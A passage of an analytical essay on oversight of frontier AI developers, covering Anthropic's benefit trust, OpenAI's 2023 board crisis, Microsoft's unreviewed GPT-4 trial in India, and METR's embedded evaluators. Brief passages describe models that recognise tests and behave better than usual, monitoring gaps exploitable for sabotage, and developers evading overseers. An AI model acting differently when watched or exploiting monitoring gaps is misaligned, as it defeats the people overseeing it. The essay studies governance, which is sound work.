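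Shareholders may also be able to end the trust. In June, Fortune (2026) described a paper that favored Anthropic's structure over OpenAI's but noted that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust. The pre-offering charter gave shareholders no way to override the trust without its consent, so loops inferred that the power to dissolve it must be in the trust agreement, a separate document.

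The size of the supermajority is therefore important. Longterm Wiki, a machine-generated reference site, records that an earlier charter let holders of 85% of the voting power change the provisions on the trust. That threshold may not have survived the offering. If the current rule counts votes in the same way as the general vote, the founders start with 50.1% and need this much support from Class A shares:

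| Votes needed to end the trust | Share of Class A votes the founders need |
|---|---|
| Two thirds | 33% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 85% | 70% |

The founders already have some of the votes needed to end the trust, because they owned about 240 million Class A shares each when Anthropic filed. Employees who own ordinary shares could add their votes. If the threshold is two-thirds, the founders might be able to end the trust with moderate support from employees and a few large funds. If it is 85%, they would need most outside investors too, though investors who dislike a costly delay might help. The calculation would be quite different if each class had to approve separately, or if the founders' special share did not count.

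### What outsiders still cannot check

Anthropic had not published the trust agreement by October 22, when the Wall Street Journal article reported that the trust's terms were undisclosed. loops had urged Anthropic to release it, along with a separate voting agreement that the charter implied the trust had signed. That agreement might oblige the trust to choose certain directors. loops thought the offering might lead Anthropic to publish both.

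The registration statement has a section on Anthropic's governance and warns investors about its risks. Securities law applies to the statement, so its description of the trust deserves more confidence than a blog post's. But an outsider needs the exact wording of the agreements to tell whether the trustees can act against shareholders' wishes, and who could stop them.

Anthropic has planned for the loss of the trust's power, and explained these contingency plans as a way to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing, says that if someone not bound by Anthropic's mission obtained the trust's share, directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. This rule is a much weaker safeguard than the trust because it leaves directors to interpret a broad purpose themselves.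 Once the founders' special share is gone, the board will also divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which makes it harder for a hostile buyer to take over quickly.

### The trust's record

Choosing directors is the trust's most visible activity. Anthropic credited Narasimhan with bringing more than 35 new medicines through a highly regulated approval process. The trust chose both him and Liddell, who make up the board's safety and risk committee, the committee closest to release decisions. This gives the trustees a good source of information, as long as managers tell the committee about problems and its members tell the trustees.

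The trust has been less effective at keeping its seats filled. The vacancy among the directors it chooses left them without a majority of the sitting board, and with one trustee seat empty, the four remaining trustees could split two-two. Both vacancies may have good reasons, since few people have the necessary expertise and no conflicts of interest. Still, the trustees would have been in a weak position if a serious dispute had arisen that summer.

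Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses the company's progress toward its mission and ends with a commentary from the trust of no more than two pages. The commentary lets trustees criticise the company in public every year. However, an annual report is too infrequent to affect most releases, and trustees may prefer to raise concerns in private to keep a good relationship with managers. Nobody has publicly reported a case in which the trust removed a director or forced Anthropic to delay a model. Outsiders can infer little from this about what the trustees would do in a crisis, because they may have had no reason to intervene or may have persuaded managers privately.

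### A check on investors or on the founders?

Anthropic argues that the trust helps it balance commercial success with the public good. When it announced Bernanke's appointment, Anthropic (2026) called the trust "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI" and stressed that trustees are independent of managers and investors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this independence lets trustees weigh the public's interests alongside those of shareholders. The filing describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". On this view, the founders' voting power keeps investors from forcing the company to release models too quickly, while the trust can act if the founders' own judgment fails. The founders could have kept control of the whole board, so giving up four of seven seats is a real concession.

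Critics doubt that the trust could resist the people who created it. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an AI Lab Watch article written before the offering, argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. It also warned that a trust can be powerless in practice even if nobody meant to sabotage it. Frazier called the selection of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped choose the first trustees, who may therefore share their commitment to safety but may also be reluctant to oppose them. Daniela Amodei now sits on the committee that receives advance notice of new trustees. Nasdaq normally requires such a committee to be independent, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls a majority of board seats.

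Mowshowitz made a different criticism, that the trust is a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The backgrounds of its current members support this view. They have experience in public health, national security, economics and physics, but none is known mainly for AI safety research. Trustees can consult experts and request an outside review without being able to test a model themselves, but they must be confident enough to reject a reassuring technical argument from people who know far more about the model.

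Critics are right that the offering strengthened the founders' position. Outsiders can infer little about the founders' commitment to safety from their special share, because founders who cared only about power or money would want it too. At the offering price, each founder's ordinary shares were worth nearly $20 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would still leave each with about $4 billion. The special share lets them keep voting control even after they give most of their stock away.

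The trust's four seats are a more informative concession because they could take control of a major decision away from the founders. How informative they are depends on whether the founders expected the trustees to use them. Investors did not seem worried that an outside body could replace Anthropic's board, since they paid more than the expected price range for its shares. They may have valued the trust's oversight, or wanted the shares so much that they accepted the risk. But if they had expected the trust to hold back profitable models for long periods, they would probably have paid less.

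## Why bodies with a veto seldom use it

Anthropic's trust has not publicly forced the company to delay a model, and OpenAI's safety committee had formally requested only two delays by May 2026, according to its chair. Directors elsewhere also seldom refuse what managers propose. In *What Do Boards Really Do?*, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach studied the minutes of eleven companies in which the Israeli government held a large stake. An NBER summary of the paper gives the sample as nine companies, 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach reported in the 2011 working paper that directors disagreed with the chief executive only 3.3% of the time and were given just one option on 99% of the issues they discussed.

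An overseer defers when it approves something it had good reason to stop. An overseer that rarely disagrees is not necessarily deferring, because competent managers mostly bring sensible proposals. But overseers also face pressures to approve that are unrelated to a proposal's merits.

### Relying on the company for information

Managers normally decide what an overseer sees, and they can win its approval without lying. A 20-page summary of 2,000 pages of test results has to omit almost everything, and people who believe a model is safe tend to omit the results they consider misleading.

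In 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board had full legal control of the company but often did not know what the company was doing. Helen Toner, then a director, learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter, according to Lopatto (2026), who covered the Musk v. Altman trial. Toner said this did not surprise her, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things". Another former director, Tasha McCauley, testified that the board oversaw the company mainly by relying on what managers told it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* quotes her as saying that the directors had little confidence that this information let them make informed decisions.

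The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, had a similar problem with the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed twice in less than five months, killing 346 people. Congress requires the FAA to delegate part of aircraft certification to manufacturers, according to Good Morning America. Boeing employees called authorized representatives act for the FAA while Boeing pays their salaries. In September 2020, after an 18-month investigation, a House of Representatives committee reported that one of these representatives had raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but had not passed them on to the FAA, according to Business Jet Traveler.

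Boeing also kept to itself an important test result about MCAS, new software that could push the aircraft's nose down. When MCAS activated unexpectedly in a flight simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to diagnose the problem and respond. Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. No rule obliged Boeing to disclose the test. More expert officials might have asked for such a test, but they could not have weighed a result they did not know about.

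The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blames the Boeing 737 MAX crashes on faulty engineering assumptions and Boeing's secrecy, as well as "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, so it is not neutral. The aircraft had met the FAA's requirements. Oversight of AI could fail in a similar way if an overseer checked only whether a model met the thresholds in a safety framework and the danger lay elsewhere.

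### Too little time to disagree

An overseer can approve a model in one meeting, but to refuse, it has to find a flaw, decide what would fix it and defend that decision to people who know the model better. Suppose 100 employees spend three months, or about 50,000 hours in total, preparing a model and the evidence that it is safe. Five directors who each give ten hours a month have 150 hours in that period for everything the company does. They can either examine a few claims thoroughly or read all of them quickly.

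Managers add to this pressure if they present only one option, as they nearly always did at the Israeli companies. A safety committee may then have to choose between a launch the company has planned in detail and a delay nobody has planned. The committee would find it easier to choose caution if managers also had to prepare an alternative, such as a month-long release to a few hundred trusted customers.

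### When the company chooses and pays its overseer

An overseer that depends on a company for income may lose that income by reporting bad news. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with high pollution potential must submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory hired and paid a private auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons and measure its emissions. The state already barred auditors from working for the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could decertify them for inaccurate reports. But a factory could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300. The price was often below the cost of taking the measurements, so auditors presumably skipped some of them.

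Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment that covered all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. They randomly selected half of the factories in each region for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
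- An independent technical agency repeated a random sample of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that there was a 20% chance of a repeat visit, but nobody announced the visits.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the agency's.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported readings below the legal limit, and many of the false readings were only just below it. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report compliance falsely, and they reported pollution levels 50% to 70% higher. In response, factories cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), with the largest cuts at the dirtiest factories.

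Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. The experiment cannot show how much each of the four changes contributed, because the factories received all of them together. Duflo and colleagues found separate, non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. They cautioned that the results might not apply to other industries.

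The changes may work best in combination. Suppose an auditor makes $1 million a year from a client and expects to keep it for another four years, but would lose it after one harsh report. An honest but harsh report would cost the auditor $4 million. If a false report has a 5% chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost $20 million in lost business, lying costs only $1 million on average. Random checks that raise the chance of exposure to 20% make the two costs equal. If somebody else assigns the auditor and guarantees the fee, the honest report costs the auditor nothing, and even a 5% chance of exposure is enough to deter lying.

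A company can also influence who sits on its board. According to TechCrunch, Altman lied to another director by saying that McCauley wanted to remove Toner, who had published a paper with some implied criticism of OpenAI's safety policy. At the trial, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, acknowledged messages from the 2023 crisis in which he had vetoed some proposed OpenAI directors and approved others, California Insider reported. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, and McCauley had understood that the nonprofit structure was meant to resist investor pressure.

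### How employees and an investor reversed a dismissal

The directors' distrust of Altman limited the sanctions they could use. They could have demanded fuller reports, but they would have had to rely on him to write them. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley also described resistance to oversight and "repeated crisis events". Dismissing Altman was the obvious remedy that did not depend on his cooperation, and the board had an undisputed right to do it.

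On November 16, 2023, OpenAI's board voted to dismiss Sam Altman and make Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. The directors were reluctant to explain their reasons. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* recounts a meeting at which Murati and other executives threatened to quit unless the directors explained themselves or resigned within 30 minutes. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees then threatened to leave. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, and the directors who still opposed him stepped down.

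A threat to resign is usually weak, because employees who leave may lose their salaries and the chance to profit from their shares. OpenAI's staff had a particular reason to worry about money, since Altman's dismissal coincided with a tender offer that would let them sell shares for cash. Microsoft removed much of this risk. Within 24 hours of the dismissal, it had completed the legal work for a new subsidiary that could hire Altman and his colleagues, according to The American Bazaar. Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment* reported that Microsoft would also acquire the equity of those who moved. Nadella testified that Microsoft had estimated that hiring them would cost nearly $25 billion.

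Toner told the court that Microsoft's involvement "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats". The directors had hoped to replace OpenAI's chief executive and keep its staff. After Microsoft's offer, they had to choose between taking Altman back and holding out, which might leave them controlling a company with almost no employees. If they valued the outcome they wanted at 10, Altman's return at 4 and an empty company at 0, they would have held out only if they thought there was more than a 40% chance that enough people would stay. That would have been hard to believe when nearly everyone was threatening to leave.

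Some employees may have made the same calculation. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, signed the letter demanding Altman's return. She later testified that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. Her signature strengthened the threat even though support for Altman was not her reason for signing.

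The crisis was not a veto of a dangerous model, and WilmerHale, the law firm the new board commissioned to review the events, rejected the idea that a safety concern had made it necessary to replace Altman. But the same pressure from employees and an investor would work just as well in a dispute about safety. They did not need to overturn the directors' decision in court or outvote them, because they could take away most of what made the company worth controlling, and the directors had no legal means of keeping it.

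The present safety committee can use its power more easily than the 2023 board could, because halting one release threatens employees' wealth far less than removing the chief executive did. A very long halt might still prompt resignations, especially if a competitor offered jobs and kept doing similar work. The committee would then face much the same choice as the board did.

### Blame and shared beliefs

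When an overseer blocks a release, everyone in the company can see the immediate cost, but nobody can see the accident that was prevented. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, and a delay that would remove the danger costs $100 million. Society should want the delay, because the expected harm is $500 million. But suppose the overseer wants to avoid blame, and expects one unit of blame for ordering the delay and ten units if it approves the model and disaster follows. The expected blame for approving is only half a unit, so the overseer approves. Society would gain from a delay whenever the chance of disaster was above 1%, but this overseer would order one only above 10%.

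Bodies with a veto can also be biased towards using it. Economists have long argued that drug regulators are too cautious because the public notices people injured by a bad drug more easily than patients who died waiting for a good one. But a committee inside an AI company is likely to hear mostly from colleagues who want to launch, so it has more reason to err towards approval, at least until something goes badly wrong.

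FAA managers overruled the agency's own experts on the 737 MAX "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020). Agency staff who answered a survey at around that time thought their managers gave priority to what the industry wanted. Boeing was under pressure to compete with Airbus, so a delay would have had an obvious cost to the company, while the benefit of preventing a crash was still hypothetical.

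Overseers who work closely with a company may also adopt its management's point of view. Duflo and colleagues cite research suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. In Gujarat, better incentives were enough to change what auditors reported, so such ties are unlikely to have been decisive there. But those auditors spent only about three days a year at each factory, whereas members of an AI company's safety committee may work with the same executives for years and believe in the same mission.

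Overseers may also agree with managers that a less careful competitor will take the lead if their company waits. This could be true, and an overseer who believes it is not simply obeying managers. But a company in a close race can make that argument about almost every release, so an overseer who always finds it convincing will hardly ever refuse one.

### A safety board that approved a test afterwards

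Even an overseer that is willing to refuse cannot block a model that nobody submits to it. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review their most capable models. Microsoft (2023) told the British government that the two companies had established the board's procedures in 2021, "well ahead of regulation". They had agreed on capability levels at which a model would need a review before it was first released or used in another product. Staff then had to record how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks. Microsoft also ran its own safety review of finished products.

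In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently resigned from OpenAI's governance division, told the New York Times that Microsoft had not followed this process in India (article by Kevin Roose, reposted with a later update in JL, 2024). Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, at first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article appeared, he said further research had shown that Bing, Microsoft's search engine, "did run a small flight" (a limited trial) with an early version of what became GPT-4.

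| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Bing showed users in India results from an early version of GPT-4 | Microsoft confirmed it, after first denying it |
| The Deployment Safety Board had not reviewed the test beforehand | Microsoft confirmed it; Campbell also described the episode at the 2026 trial |
| The board gave its approval later | Microsoft's second statement |
| The board found out through reports that Bing was behaving strangely | Kokotajlo's account |
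| The board did nothing to stop a wider release | Kokotajlo's account; a later approval is consistent with it |
| Altman did not tell OpenAI's nonprofit board about the test | *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* |

*Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* dates public testing of the chatbot in India to November 2022 and reports user complaints from that time about its erratic behaviour. This makes Kokotajlo's account of how the board found out more plausible, but he heard the story from others.

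Nobody has shown that the trial hurt anyone, and Campbell told the court that the model did not present a huge risk. She objected to the precedent because she wanted OpenAI to have reliable safety procedures before its models became more powerful. The breach may have been an honest mistake by engineers who run small trials all the time and did not think of this one as a release. If so, the rule failed because the people who had to apply it did not recognise when it applied.

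By the time the board considered the test, the public had already used the model. Refusing would have meant telling Microsoft to withdraw a running model and admitting that the process had failed, and approving avoided both. If a body often approves what has already happened, employees may conclude that they can ask later and stop treating prior approval as a requirement.

There may have been other lapses. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* also reports that Toner discovered that the safety board had approved only one of several features that directors thought it had approved. According to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*, Murati testified that Altman had said a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need the safety board's review. Musk's lawyers alleged that OpenAI had released the model without one. Their hired expert witness, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia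 Law School, said that no board should accept such conduct even if the model proved safe. But his opinion assumed that the allegation was true and did not help establish it. The evidence about India is much stronger, because Microsoft confirmed it against its own interest.

### What a low number of vetoes can mean

A developer that expects a refusal may fix the problem before it submits the model. Suppose a developer considers releasing 40 models over several years, and eight of them have a serious problem. A weak overseer has a 10% chance of catching each problem, while a strong one has a 90% chance. A developer with a strong overseer may submit its models as they are or check them carefully first. In this example, careful checking has a seven in eight chance of fixing each problem.

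| | Weak overseer | Strong overseer, developer does not prepare | Strong overseer, developer prepares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious problems left at submission, on average | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Vetoes, on average | 0.8 | 7.2 | 0.9 |
| Dangerous models released, on average | 7.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Chance of no vetoes at all | 43% | Almost zero | 38% |

The weak overseer issues almost the same number of vetoes as the strong overseer with a well-prepared developer, but lets through 72 times as many dangerous models. A record with no vetoes is about equally likely in either case. Many vetoes would be more informative, showing both that the overseer was willing to act and that the developer kept submitting models that were not ready.

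The Gujarat experiment suggests that this kind of preparation happens. Factories cut their pollution, presumably because they knew the regulator would now receive accurate reports. Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator saved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, and those factories made the largest cuts. Counting only penalties could therefore have missed much of the new system's effect.

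A developer that expects a veto can also avoid the overseer. It might keep a risky model for internal use, describe a new model as a minor update, or release it to a small group of users and call this a trial. None of these would add to the number of vetoes. Any count of vetoes should therefore come with a complete list of models, including internal ones and limited trials, so that outsiders can work out what share the overseer reviewed.

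Records of milder interventions would also help. The Israeli boards rarely disagreed with the chief executive, but they asked for more information on 8% of the issues they discussed and took the initiative on about another 8%. In 63% of meetings they did at least one of these things or departed from his position. This is consistent with the low rates per issue, since a board that intervenes on one issue in five and considers five issues at a meeting has about a 67% chance of intervening at least once. The records should also show how long each intervention delayed a release.

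The most useful documents would be the first version of each submission and the version the overseer approved. If developers regularly added safeguards or repeated tests between the two, the overseer probably had some influence. Records of withdrawn submissions would also suggest influence. A first submission approved without changes is harder to interpret, since the developer may have prepared well or the overseer may have asked for nothing.

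Independent retesting would help most with that problem. Suppose outside experts retested ten of the approved models in the example, chosen at random, and could detect every serious problem. They would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one if the overseer was weak, but less than a 3% chance if the overseer was strong and the developer prepared well. The retests would therefore distinguish the two cases far better than the number of vetoes does. Real tests would miss some problems, and ten models is a large sample for a single developer, but even a few retests could help distinguish a weak overseer from a strong one.

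In Gujarat, an excess of readings just below the legal limit pointed to false reporting. Outsiders would likewise have reason to look more closely if a developer's models repeatedly scored just below the level that would require stronger safeguards, though with so few models the pattern could easily be a coincidence.

### Designs that make refusal easier

The Gujarat results support stopping developers from choosing and directly paying their own evaluators. A separate body could assign the evaluators, pay them fixed fees from a common fund that developers pay into, and have a second team repeat a random sample of the tests. Rotating evaluators is unlikely to be enough on its own, because Gujarat already required auditors to change clients every three years and false reporting was still widespread.

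Random assignment would be harder in AI than in Gujarat, because there are only a few frontier developers and few organisations can test their models well. An evaluator that has worked with one company for years may also understand its systems much better than a newcomer would. A compromise would be to let evaluators stay with the same company, but pay them from a central fund and give the developer no say over whether they continue. Random checks by another team would still expose a careless or compromised evaluator.

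An overseer also needs its own staff who can look at test results without going through managers. The FAA employed experts whose managers overruled them, which suggests that technical staff should also be able to send a written disagreement straight to the people who hold the veto. The overseer should have to answer it in writing, so that anyone who later investigates a decision can see what the experts advised.

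Graded sanctions would help an overseer that is worried but not certain. It could first demand a particular test, then limit a release to a few customers, then halt it for a fixed period, and dismiss an executive only for deliberate deception. The Gujarat regulator's penalties rose with the severity of the violation. OpenAI's board showed in 2023 how hard it is to succeed with the most drastic measure. A small sanction gives employees little reason to leave. It also gives the overseer time to gather evidence before a larger confrontation and to explain its concerns to staff, which OpenAI's directors failed to do in 2023.

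Requiring the overseer's explicit approval, instead of allowing a release unless the overseer objects, can also shift some of the burden to the company's managers. An overseer that is busy, divided or afraid of blame will let a release go ahead if it only has a veto, but the same inaction holds the model back if approval is required. Managers then have to supply whatever the overseer needs to decide. A deadline would protect the company from endless delay, but it would preserve the default only if it required the overseer to give reasons. If approval became automatic when time ran out, managers could get it by submitting a complicated case late.

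The 737 MAX shows the limits of this approach, because it could not carry passengers until the FAA certified it, and the FAA did. The Indian trial went ahead without the approval that the companies' own process required. A developer could make such a lapse harder by having its software block every model from users outside the company until the overseer enters an authorisation. Engineers would then no longer have to decide whether a small trial counted as a release, though somebody would still have to make sure that the software covered every route to the public.

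## Outside evaluators who can publish without permission

A developer can keep the final say over its releases and still give up some control over what the public learns about them. Anthropic did this in 2026 by bringing in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. It committed to the idea in September, and on October 15 it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work. METR cannot stop Anthropic from training or releasing a model, but it can tell the public how dangerous it thinks the model is.

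Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst dangers appear while a company uses a model internally. The risk also depends on the controls around the model, for example on whether the company's monitors cover every place it runs. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual.

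### What METR can see and publish

Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and a workspace. They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's risk assessment team, according to Akinai's Japanese report of October 23, 2026. They may also publish their conclusions, and Anthropic cannot veto them, as Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

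METR had less freedom under its earlier terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain that Anthropic could have blocked their review or redacted any part of it, though it did neither. They worked only from the company's internal Risk Report and expected future terms to be different.

For METR's first major report from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the company could redact anything that was not already public. Begeek's *Anthropic laisse des chercheurs regarder dans les coulisses de ses IA* (2026) described narrower exceptions to free publication, limited to sensitive information. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. It could also disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended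 significantly on the missing material. METR began this work in August, before the announcement, so later assessments may have narrower exceptions.

### How a redaction might work

Suppose METR stages 30 acts of sabotage to test Anthropic's monitoring system, and the system misses 12, all on a group of servers it did not cover. METR concludes that the monitoring is inadequate. Anthropic asks METR to remove the numbers and the description of the servers, because an attacker could exploit the gap. The terms of their agreement would determine what the public learns.

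| Terms | What the public would learn |
|---|---|
| Anthropic can veto the report | Nothing |
| Anthropic can redact anything, and METR cannot mention it | METR tested the monitoring system |
| METR can share its conclusion and disclose redactions | The monitoring is inadequate, and Anthropic removed evidence that was important to this conclusion |
| METR can also say whether a redaction was justified | The same, and METR thinks Anthropic should hide the location of the gap until it fixes it, but could safely publish the numbers |
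| Anthropic cannot redact anything | The system missed 12 of 30 attempts, all on servers it did not cover |

If METR can share its conclusion and disclose that material was redacted, journalists and legislators know what to ask Anthropic about. But if the miss rate is redacted, they can't tell whether the system missed 4% or 40% of the attempts, so Anthropic could still present a serious failing as a minor one.

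A right to comment on redactions makes concealment harder because readers can then learn something from a redaction. Suppose 10 out of 100 reports contain evidence that would embarrass the company, and the company redacts it every time. It also redacts trade secrets from 27 of the other 90. If METR cannot mention redactions, readers know only that each report has a 10% chance of hiding something embarrassing. If METR discloses them, the chance is 27% for the 37 redacted reports and zero for the rest. If METR can also say which redactions are unjustified, and is right 90% of the time, it will object to nine of the embarrassing redactions and an average of 2.7 of the others. A redaction that METR objects to then has about a 77% chance of hiding something embarrassing.

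The company could make disclosure useless by redacting something from every report. Readers would see the same notice each time, and the chance would return to 10%. This could easily happen without bad intent, since most detailed accounts of frontier AI research contain trade secrets. METR's opinion of each redaction would then matter much more than the fact that Anthropic had made one.

### What METR has found since October

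In its November 5 report, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

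Much of this depends on Anthropic's version of an index that combines benchmark scores. METR estimated that the company's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

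Outsiders have little chance of settling such questions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal. Six weeks earlier, Cotra (2026) had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that scientists should be able to read an evaluator's report and form their own views. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thought publishing the evidence would also help people recognise an evaluator that was too friendly to the company.

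Anthropic said it made the redactions to protect confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. That is plausible in this case, because a detailed account of how a company doubled its rate of progress would help competitors and could make the race more dangerous. The UK Parliament has not been able to see the evidence either. On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic about the report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied a week later that the company could not give the committee the unredacted version. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was continuing to assess.

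METR's access revealed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it wrote privately. The public version of its August Risk Report acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was consistent with 1.97, but readers couldn't tell from it how close to two Anthropic thought the factor was. Anthropic could presumably have redacted the private wording but chose not to.

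The difference mattered for the threshold on automated AI research in Anthropic's safety framework. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, also published on November 5, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR had reviewed Anthropic's reports before it had employee-like access. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of the section on automated research in the company's February Risk Report, along with an updated review covering changes it expected Anthropic to make. If METR's comments prompted those changes, an evaluator without a veto can still influence what a company says about its models. None of these reviews is known to have delayed a release.

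### Gyges's objections

The arrangement's most forceful critic, the blogger SE Gyges, argued that METR was too close to Anthropic, too small and too easy to dismiss (*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). Gyges was writing in September, before Anthropic had announced the terms.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to accountants' standards of independence. METR also disclosed in its November report that one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. This is a sensible precaution, but evaluators who might one day want to work at Anthropic still have a reason to stay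 on good terms with it.

The financial claims are partly right. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers. But it uses "significant free tokens", which let it run the companies' models without paying. Gyges considers these tokens equivalent to money, which is an overstatement because METR cannot pay salaries with them. Still, if a company cut METR off, it would have to replace the tokens or do less research.

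Gyges also traced $10 million of METR's funding through a programme at RAND, a research organisation, to Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3 of Anthropic's safety framework, used to run Coefficient Giving and is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. METR's list of supporters includes neither RAND nor Coefficient Giving, but the list is incomplete. Gyges thinks RAND probably received the money on the understanding that METR would get it, but has no proof. In August, METR's *Updates* reported commitments of about $71 million over six months. If that included the $10 million, METR could probably survive without it, since it was roughly a seventh of the total.

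Gyges put METR's staff at about 35 and doubted that more than a tiny fraction worked directly on evaluations. METR's website lists 25 technical and seven operations staff, apart from its leaders and policy staff. The total is about right, but the technical share is larger than Gyges implied, even if some of those 25 do other research. For the November report, two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks, or roughly 1,100 working hours, on one question. METR can therefore investigate a few subjects thoroughly, but six people cannot monitor a company with thousands of employees.

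Gyges is also right that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an earlier post on the Alignment Forum, says that METR had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Anthropic's power to revoke METR's authority matters most when METR has something damaging to report. METR warned in November that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, so it has a reason to be lenient about them. Even an honest evaluator can depend on the company it evaluates, as with the auditors in Gujarat.

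### Accenture and SecureBio

Anthropic says its evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. It argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It says outsiders with deep access should therefore examine this information and share their conclusions.

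METR meets these criteria fairly well, but Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic also named as an evaluator, has a much more obvious conflict of interest. Anthropic (2025) announced in December 2025 that the two companies were forming a business group to help other companies adopt Claude, and that about 30,000 Accenture professionals would receive training on it. A harsh report could hurt sales of a product Accenture is promoting.

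SecureBio specialises in biological risks and had already helped develop several of the virology tests that Anthropic used on an earlier model, according to the reference page *SecureBio*. An evaluator that helped design a company's tests knows them well but may be slow to see their flaws.

It is unclear who pays Accenture and SecureBio for their evaluations. If Anthropic does, it could reward a lenient evaluator with more work, the problem that a central fund solved in Gujarat. Anthropic was also in early discussions with Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Outsiders cannot repeat a test if the company redacts the evidence behind it.

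### Bank examiners and the power to stay

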